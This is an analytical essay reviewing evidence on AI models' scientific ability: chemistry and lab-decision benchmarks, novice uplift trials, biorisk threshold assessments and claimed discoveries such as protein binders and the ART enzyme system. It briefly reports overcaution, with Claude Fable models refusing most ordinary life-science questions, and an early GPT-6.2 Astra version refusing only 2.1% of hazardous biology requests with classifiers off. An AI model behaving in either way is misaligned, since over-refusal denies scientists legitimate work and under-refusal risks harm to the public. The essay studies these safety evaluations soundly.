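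GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 65% on counting hydrogen-bond donors, however long it reasoned, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored close to 100%. The newer model may use a different convention, such as counting an NH₂ group as two donors rather than one. If so, adding a line to the prompt specifying the convention would fix most of the errors.

For the reaction test, Wang and colleagues chose 40 successes and 40 failures from each of eight common reaction types. The model receives the ingredients, the intended product and the conditions, including the solvent, temperature and duration, and predicts whether the reaction produced enough of the product. Wang and colleagues compare its predictions with those of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features of a reaction to estimate its chance of success.

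Logistic regression beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Claude Opus 5 beat it on the eighth, the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, which joins a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring. With 80 reactions per type, this one win could easily be luck. More reasoning time did not help significantly and made some models worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the knowledge and intuition to reason about standard reactions. The comparison does not quite establish that, because they trained the statistical method on the company's own data, so it, unlike the language models, could learn which ingredients tend to fail on that equipment. A chemist new to Onepot would have the same disadvantage as the language models, so testing a few outside chemists would show how much of the gap comes from local experience. Either way, a laboratory with its own records should train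 a simple predictor on them before relying on a language model's predictions.

Most of the models outside the Claude family were also too optimistic. Training on published chemistry, which is biased towards success, would encourage this. How much it matters depends on how often a laboratory's reactions succeed. If 80% succeed, a model that usually predicts success will often be right, but the same habit gives a score of only about 50% on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures.

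In the last task, the model sees two Suzuki couplings (reactions that join two carbon atoms) that differ only in the catalyst. One worked and one failed, and the model must say which one worked. No model did significantly better than guessing, but with only 95 pairs, chance alone could move a score by about ten points in either direction. A model that picked the right catalyst 57% of the time might be useful over thousands of reactions, but its score on this task would usually not be significantly better than guessing.

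### Gamow Labs' LabBench: what to do next

Each of the 20 tasks in Gamow Labs' LabBench, from September 2026, concerns a decision that a real laboratory had to make in drug discovery or genomics. The agent gets the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. The laboratory's own interpretation and decision are hidden from the agent and supply the criteria for marking. LabBench is separate from FutureHouse's older LAB-Bench, which Rodriques (2024) announced as a set of 2,457 questions.

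GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Opus took a median of 35 minutes per task and Astra took 5, but Opus did not do better overall.

Reilly and colleagues sorted the criteria by what the agent had to do. Across the five agents, the pass rate was 47% for identifying what something is and 21% for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent scored 9% on the 70 criteria about experimental design.

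GPT-6 Astra did much better on the main decision in each task than it did overall, meeting 52% of the 23 criteria that Reilly and colleagues classed as core decisions. It often reached the same broad conclusion as the laboratory but could not specify the experiment that should follow.

In one task, agents had to choose the conditions for preparing DNA for sequencing. An enzyme called Tn5 cuts the DNA into fragments, and the laboratory had tried different amounts of enzyme for different times. Under one condition, fragment lengths peaked at 210 letters, with few long fragments. Under another, they peaked at 238 letters, but there was also a broad shoulder of fragments longer than 1,000 letters, which the enzyme had not cut properly. The laboratory chose the first condition, but all five agents ignored the shoulder and chose the second, apparently because its peak was higher.

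In a task about drug response, four compounds killed cells, and one of them also strongly activated NF-κB, a protein that switches on many genes. The records didn't show whether NF-κB caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents rightly designed an experiment to find out, but they ranked it second.

Reilly and colleagues then picked five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and ran GPT-6 Astra again with one sentence added to each prompt. The sentence pointed to evidence or a principle without giving the answer. In the NF-κB task it was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra now made all five decisions correctly:

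| Task | Criteria met without the hint | Criteria met with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments (drug response) | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Choice of candidate genes from transcription data | 50% | 82% |
| Comparison of evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Preparation of DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

The hints added no biological information. Astra could already recall or work out that a shoulder of long fragments is a bad sign, but it had not checked for one. Each task had only one hinted run, but luck is unlikely to explain why all five decisions were corrected. Even if a rerun without hints would have fixed each decision 30% of the time, it would have fixed all five only about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵).

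Calling this a failure to use knowledge is fair, but the word "knowledge" understates the gap. To write the NF-κB hint, someone had to see that the decision depended on distinguishing a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. Once an agent has designed several experiments and only one of them can do that, the hint practically gives away the answer. Experienced supervisors make this kind of remark, so the hints show that a supervised agent could be much more useful than a score of 41% suggests. They are weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone.

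A laboratory could test whether general advice helps as much as tailored hints. It could write a checklist ("check the controls", "read the whole distribution", "first run the experiment that could prove you wrong") before seeing any of the tasks, and give the same list with every task. If scores rose as much as they did with tailored hints, the weakness would be easy to fix.

In the sequencing task, Astra correctly switched to the laboratory's condition, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%, a gain of about one criterion. It still missed most of what the laboratory had considered relevant.

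### Trusting the recorded decision

LabBench treats the laboratory's actual decision as the correct answer. Laboratories choose experiments for many reasons, including which materials and staff are available, and these reasons may not appear in the records. Two good teams with the same evidence might choose differently. If they agreed 60% of the time, an agent as good as either team would match the recorded decision only 60% of the time, and Astra's 52% on core decisions would be close to the highest score anyone could expect. The actual rate of agreement could be estimated by asking a few outside teams to make the same decisions without seeing what the laboratory chose.

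Of LabBench's 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent. Some of these must be hard but fair, as the hints showed for the five decisions. Others may reflect one team's preferences. Reilly and colleagues had biologists verify every task, but they also reworked tasks that a model solved too easily. Like the filtering of Humanity's Last Exam, this step tends to keep flawed criteria as well as difficult ones.

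Outsiders cannot check this, because most of the records are private, as are Onepot's reactions. MedChemBench has the opposite problem, because its sources are public and a model's developer can look them up. An independent group could audit private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or benchmark makers could publish old tasks as they replace them.

The benchmarks' makers also have a commercial interest in the results. Gamow Labs ends its announcement by offering to produce such tasks at scale, so it benefits when the best models fail its benchmark. Onepot concludes that progress requires private experimental data and feedback from a real laboratory, both of which it has. OpenAI benefits from high scores instead, and its two tests show its newest models improving quickly. MedChemBench and LabBench still agree on the main point, that models were much better at reading evidence than at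 using it to make choices. This agreement is reassuring because their makers have opposite interests in the scores.

### Bio-Probe and AISLE: letting the experiment decide

A test can score the model against what an experiment found instead of against someone's past decision. OpenAI tried this with Bio-Probe, an internal test described in the GPT-6.2 system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of the test but no score.

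A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

With 21 results, only a very good forecaster would clearly do better than chance. Coin flips would match 15 or more of the results about 4% of the time, so 14 correct predictions would be very little evidence of skill. Results from the same academic may be related, which would weaken the evidence further. Scientists also tend to test ideas they believe in. If 14 of the 21 hypotheses were supported, a model could get two-thirds right by predicting that every one would be.

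Good forecasts would still help a laboratory choose experiments, though the experiment most likely to succeed is often not the best choice. Measured by Shannon entropy, an experiment with a 95% chance of a positive result yields 0.29 bits of information on average, while one with a 50% chance yields one bit. A model that reliably recognised experiments with nearly certain outcomes could save a laboratory from running them.

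AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which an international group released two days after BioBasicsBench, connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, according to DeepTech深科技. In the main task, the model had to find a mixture of four to eight ingredients that matched a target colour. It proposed a recipe, machines mixed and measured it, and the model used the result to choose the next recipe, usually for 12 rounds. The whole study included 4,079 physical experiments.

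Few recipes met the strict standard. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs succeeded in Sydney, compared with 15 in the matching task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs did. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in a simulated laboratory and 16.46 in the real ones, which is a strong reason not to rely on simulated results alone. But the difference between the two cities suggests that the equipment caused some of the failures. Repeatedly mixing the best-known recipe and counting how often it met the standard would show how high a score the equipment allows.

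The group also introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through some runs. The model got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, the best model at ordinary optimisation, recovered in none of its three runs, although a model that recovers 60% of the time would fail three out of three about one time in 16.

After one such error, Claude repeated an old recipe, which was the right experiment. The result differed from the earlier one, and Claude concluded that the system had changed. But its calculations still mixed measurements from before and after the change, and it recovered only in the last round. Kimi identified the same kind of inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

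## Whether people do better with a model's help, and how danger is judged

People who use a scientific assistant want to know whether their own work will improve. Uplift puts a number on this:

uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it

If 10% of people complete a task without the model and 20% with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report a ratio instead. The risk ratio here is 2. The odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures between the two groups, is (20/80) / (10/90), or 2.25. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more able or more motivated to begin with.

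A benchmark score doesn't show how well people would do without the model. It also leaves out the user, who has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice. Suppose a model can give the right procedure for 80% of problems. A student's questions get that procedure from it 75% of the time, she follows it rather than a worse suggestion 80% of the time, and she has the manual skill to make it work half the time. She will succeed on 24% of problems (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50). If she could have managed 20% with textbooks and videos, a model that scores 80% has given her an uplift of four percentage points. Uplift can be negative if she drops sound ideas of her own for confident wrong answers.

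### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind up to that time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group.

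The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling plasmids, producing a harmless virus that carries genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to a model could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and nine completions were too few for a precise estimate. The result is good evidence against a huge effect, but it does little to rule out a moderate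 one. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

Results were better in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The people with models also finished about six days earlier. The *p*-value for the difference in success was 0.059, but the test was one-sided, so it checked only for a benefit. A rough two-sided 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to +29 percentage points. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without.

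The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the last four tasks. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

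How people used the models may explain some of this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle a flask. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for the plasmid task they often suggested wrong DNA sequences or reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

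The models were the best of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small effect.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, reported a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices questions and computing tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

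The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. The plain ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The effect is still very large, and it appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. Novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% with models and 10.4% without on the test about human pathogens.

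The study covers a range of benchmarks but had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background answered the knowledge questions, with access to models on some tasks and not on others. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the computing tasks, usually one each. A few participants also found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online in full.

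Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models. They might have matched the novices with more time, and they would presumably also have scored higher with a model.

On most benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices who had several models to choose from. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%, so a novice who copied the model's answers would have scored about twice as high. This is the clearest evidence that results depend on the user even when a task requires no physical skill. Most participants (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, but someone who knows little biology may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

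### How both studies can be right

| | Hong and colleagues | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 10 on knowledge questions, 47 on computing tasks |
| Product | Living cells, plasmids, virus, measurements | Written answers and code |
| Longest effort | Eight weeks | 13 hours on one task |
| Success without models | 6.6% on the three core tasks | About 5% |
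| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The studies measured different things, so their results can differ without conflicting, even though a ratio of 3.4 lies outside the laboratory trial's interval. The computer study required only a written answer, so a participant who recognised the model's best answer could submit it unchanged. In the laboratory trial, a participant with a perfect answer still had to keep cells alive.

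When a procedure is long, real help with one part is also hard to detect from the share of people who complete the whole procedure. Suppose only one in ten of the people who master cell culture go on to complete the other two core tasks. If models raise success in cell culture from 55% to 69%, the share who complete all three rises from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial of 153 people could not detect that difference.

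The comparison group also matters. Models did not help on one benchmark in the computer study, a long virology design task for which all participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Much of the improvement elsewhere may have come from finding information, which helps less if someone already has the right paper or a good video. This evidence is limited because the participants' prompt was missing a required section and some models refused to help.

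Both studies used models that are more than a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the plasmid task in particular might go better with them. But the improvement may be smaller than hoped, since GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of its attempts at planning a cloning project in the Benchling test described earlier.

### Experts working with newer models

The best-documented exercises with newer models and trained scientists come from safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two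 kinds of team apart.

Anthropic and the company that ran the exercise conclude that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. They may be right, but every team had the model, so nobody can tell how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it. There were also only five teams, so one strong or weak biologist could have changed the result.

Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Such opinions call for some caution. In the laboratory trial, between the second and eighth weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did.

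*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. The teams were allowed 16 hours, or two working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The plans probably would not work, so the time saved is of doubtful value unless a specialist can use them as first drafts and repair them.

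Anthropic concluded from the exercise that the model supports literature review and computational analysis very well but is poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter. The laboratory decision tests gave similar results by a different method. This suggests that experts gain more from the model than novices do, because experts can supply the missing judgement. Measuring the gain would require a trial that randomly assigns scientists to work with or without the model.

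### How test scores enter judgements of danger

Developers also test models on biology because a model that helps with vaccines might help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

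CB-1 concerns how much a model helps people, but much of the evidence for it comes from tests the model takes alone. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it passes a mark set in advance. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the mark is the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two long virology tasks, the mark is 80%, and the model scored 81% and 87%. Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, and says that, as a precaution, it treats the model as having crossed it.

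The CB-2 assessment relies mostly on human judgement. Specialists try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insight that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of three chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

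Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement and technical calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A research assistant would need to do well in these same areas, so the safety documents give a more sober picture of scientific competence than the product pages do. The incentives also differ, because strengths help to advertise a model and weaknesses found in a safety assessment make its release easier to justify.

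Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the same weaknesses. In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents closely, agrees with that decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

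A verdict of "not crossed" also depends on how the threshold is defined. In June, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the test used to be whether a model could significantly help, and is now whether it can functionally substitute for an expert. A model can now provide significant uplift and still fall below CB-2, so decisions before and after the change are not directly comparable.

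*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. It cites the small number of experts and the lack of any disclosed third-party check. It also argues that one automated test on designing RNA sequences may have understated the model's ability. The people who took that test had two to three hours and, by the review's estimate, two to ten times the model's resources.

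OpenAI appears to have used the same test, with the same 57 human scores, when it reported a high percentile for GPT-Rosalind. If a developer is advertising a scientific assistant, giving the model ten tries and the humans one may exaggerate how well the model compares. When a developer is checking for danger, the concern is that too few tries may miss what the model can do.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

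OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio found "mixed changes" from earlier models rather than a step change in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the virology test and did as well on an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so clever guessing is unlikely to explain its score.

SecureBio considered a finding about safeguards its most important, and no knowledge score could have revealed it. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and also trains the model itself to refuse them. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous test, whereas previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full public safeguards had refused every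 request throughout.

The virology score reflects the model's knowledge rather than the help the public gets from it. That knowledge still affects the risk, because safeguards can fail and some approved users work with fewer of them.

### Precaution and its costs

The case for acting on such scores starts from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. Restriction then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. A score that makes danger merely plausible can therefore be enough to justify restriction, although a 1% chance of competence would not support a claim that a model works like a skilled scientist.

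Better evidence also takes time to gather, and models improve in the meantime. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio combines several biology benchmarks into an index and finds that scores rise clearly with each generation of models. The index does not measure uplift, but the steady rise is a reason to prepare before a trial confirms the harm.

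Trials with novices also don't cover everyone who might misuse a model. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". People with scientific training can catch errors that caused the students in the laboratory trial to fail.

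Critics of the written tests also have good arguments. Ho and Berg (2025) questioned them in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. The laboratory trial has since shown that models scoring far above the expert average on virology questions did not give novices a large advantage in the lab. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated DNA design tests because a good score may be weak evidence that the designs would work in a living system.

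Leading models have passed the expert-average mark on the virology test since 2025, so the mark also cannot show whether a new leading model is more dangerous than the last. The cost calculation has a similar problem, because anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify restricting almost any model on almost any evidence.

These restrictions hinder scientists. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refused most of the questions in OpenAI's life-science benchmark, which were written by scientists and concern ordinary research. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards blocked a lot of harmless work.

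Developers already act before a threshold is clearly crossed. Anthropic placed extra restrictions on Mythos 5 and its successors while judging them to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this explicit by adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Written tests could be used when the bottleneck is finding information, but for hands-on work a developer would need to watch people try. Short trials of a single skill such as cell culture would be more practical than repeating the eight-week study, because about half of novices succeed unaided. Even so, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to 69% would require about 185 people in each group.

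## What announced discoveries show

Scientists are judged by their findings and hardly ever by their exam marks, and defenders of general-purpose models can ask that the models be judged the same way. If a model has designed proteins that work, it matters much less that a benchmark had too few questions on spectra or a faulty answer key. This is the best reply to the argument that broad claims about these models go beyond the evidence, because readers can inspect the research itself instead of inferring research ability from a test.

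One sound example of a model doing a certain kind of research is enough to refute the claim that models cannot do it. A claim of broad competence needs more evidence, because a single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed again, or at what other tasks.

### Results confirmed at the bench

In Anthropic's protein campaign, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs bound their targets, and some bound very tightly. Biochemists measure this with the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration at which a binder occupies half of its target. When there is much more binder than target,

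share of target occupied = concentration / (concentration + *K*)

Binders that differ widely in strength may all count as hits. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a dissociation constant (*K*<sub>D</sub>) of 5 nanomolar occupies 67% of its target, while one with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. Anthropic reports binders with a *K*<sub>D</sub> below 10 nanomolar for at least six targets. Claude matched or beat the best published result for at least four targets.

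One target was TNFα, an inflammation-triggering protein that the drug Humira blocks. Several expert groups had struggled to design binders for it. Claude Opus 4.8 produced several, including some that also bound the monkey and mouse versions of the protein, which makes animal studies easier. Claude Mythos Preview failed on TNFα even though it is the more capable model overall, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

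Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the designs, describes a division of labour in which a general model plans the campaign, specialised tools design the molecules and an automated laboratory measures them. Claude did a substantial share of the work. It chose which part of each protein to target, combined the design programs and screened the candidates, which can take a specialist weeks. To find out how much the success depended on Claude, someone would have to give a fixed script and a human expert the same programs and computing time, then compare their results with Claude's.

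Claude also showed sound judgement in the chemical analysis that Anthropic published alongside the proteins. Claude Opus 5 noticed four broad peaks in an NMR spectrum and suggested that they came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed adding heavy water, which replaces such hydrogens and makes their peaks shrink or vanish. The contract laboratory had independently run the same check. Given the new data, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. This was a standard test on a single sample, but agents in Gamow Labs' LabBench often failed to choose the experiment that a working laboratory chose.

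Laboratories can also test protocols. Biomni, an agent from Stanford, gives a general-purpose model access to biological software and databases. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, experts rated its DNA cloning protocols at about 4.5 out of 5 across ten tests, level with protocols by human experts and far above those from Claude 4 Sonnet alone. The only other evidence for Biomni's protocols is that a DNA synthesis laboratory made the sequence one of them specified.

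Tools made an even larger difference in a case study Anthropic describes. Several agents, including Claude and Biomni, had to retrieve viral sequences from a public database, and even the best were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added an ordinary retrieval program. A model's success in a field with good software therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would do in a field without it.

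### What to ask about a claimed discovery

Five questions help to decide how much a discovery adds to the case for broad competence. The protein campaign does well on most of them:

| Question | Why it matters | The protein campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do, and what did people do? | People may have supplied the main idea | People chose the targets and wrote a long prompt, and Claude ran the campaign |
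| Was the finding new? | The model may have repeated something it learned in training | Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original |
| How many attempts failed? | A rare success may be luck | 966 designs were not confirmed binders, and a sixteenth target gave inconclusive data |
| Who confirmed it? | Developers have a stake in the result | Two outside companies |
| What would an ordinary method have found? | Existing software may do as well | Anthropic compared Claude with a public average and contest entries |

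Failed projects are easy to leave out of an announcement. A developer that starts 100 projects, each with a 2% chance of success, can expect two discoveries. A reader who hears only about those two will think the model far more reliable than it is. Anthropic avoided this problem within the protein campaign by publishing the data for all the designs. A developer could avoid it across campaigns by announcing its projects before starting them. The projects should also differ from one another, because success with 14 protein targets does little to predict whether a model can work out why a cell culture keeps dying.

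### The enzyme system that Claude's agents found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and reported one of the lab's first results, which Claude reached "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The result came from a search concerning reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biotechnologists use them in genome engineering.

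Anthropic's team asked Claude to find new systems built around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

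While pursuing a tangent, an agent read the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing up the finding, it counted the repeats, looked for similar systems and checked earlier papers. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. ART occurs in jumbo phages, which are very large viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, lie beside the enzyme's gene.

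In CRISPR, a similar array stores the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. ART lacks the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, and nobody knows what it does. Anthropic's scientists found that ART's array produces separate short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have some function. But the team has no proof that the enzyme does anything, or that it acts on these RNAs.

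The phrase "novel enzyme system" is easy to misread. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic credits Claude with noticing the array and the partner protein.

### Whether noticing a pattern is a discovery

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed this criticism. The history of CRISPR supports it, since researchers noticed the repeats in 1987 and the experiments showing that they help bacteria resist viruses came 20 years later. But that history also supports Anthropic, because nobody could ask what the repeats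 did until someone had noticed them.

ART is good evidence that agents can search a very large database and recognise something unusual, but not yet that they can work out a mechanism. Recul quotes outside scientists including the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who called the work "genuinely intriguing", and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who stressed that the results are preliminary.

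Researchers also differ on how much credit the agents deserve. Anthropic says that people only wrote the opening prompt and did the later laboratory work. But even a short prompt can contain a lot of expertise. In bacteria, reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and RNA encoded beside them, so a biologist who tells agents to look there has already picked a promising place. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, because they worked from a broad direction and picked out what mattered in the data on their own.

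Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary software tends to miss finds like this. A standard search looks for relatives of known components and sorts them by features that someone chose in advance, so it overlooks other kinds of anomalies. Human experts can spot these but cannot read billions of sequences. This account is fair, but standard searches have also found new CRISPR systems, and programs for finding repeated DNA are decades old. An easy control would be to run one of those programs on the DNA beside all the enzymes and see how high ART ranked. If it ranked near the top, the agent's main contribution was the useful idea of looking for repeats.

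Anthropic could also rerun the search, which takes less than a day. If most reruns found ART, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The quality of the other 18 reports matters too, because a system that produces one good lead and 18 poor ones is less useful than one whose leads are mostly correct. Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory work on ART, so the result still needs the outside confirmation that the protein binders had.

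### Mestre's earlier work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he found the pattern first. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). His private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems, all unpublished.

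Mestre has stopped using Claude, but he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on earlier knowledge and human direction much more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

*Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from his conversations with Claude. Recul reports that the company did not answer CNN's request for comment.

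Yoon and colleagues' search transcripts show Claude identifying ART by examining the DNA directly, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. The model very likely found the pattern in the data, but something in its training or the prompt may still have made it more likely to look in the right place.

Who found the pattern first is a separate question from how capable the agents are. If Mestre found it in 2022 and Claude found it again without help, Mestre has priority, but the result is better evidence of the agents' competence, because an expert had independently thought the same pattern worth studying. If his drafts were in the model's training data, or if the people who wrote the prompt already knew where to look, the result is much weaker evidence. Dated drafts could settle who was first. An outside auditor could search the training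 data for distinctive passages from those drafts, and the full prompt would show how much direction people gave.

### Why a proof is easier to judge

Mathematicians can settle much more of such a dispute by checking the proof. In August, Anthropic wrote that agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. These questions, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had been open for decades. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a problem that carried a million-dollar prize.

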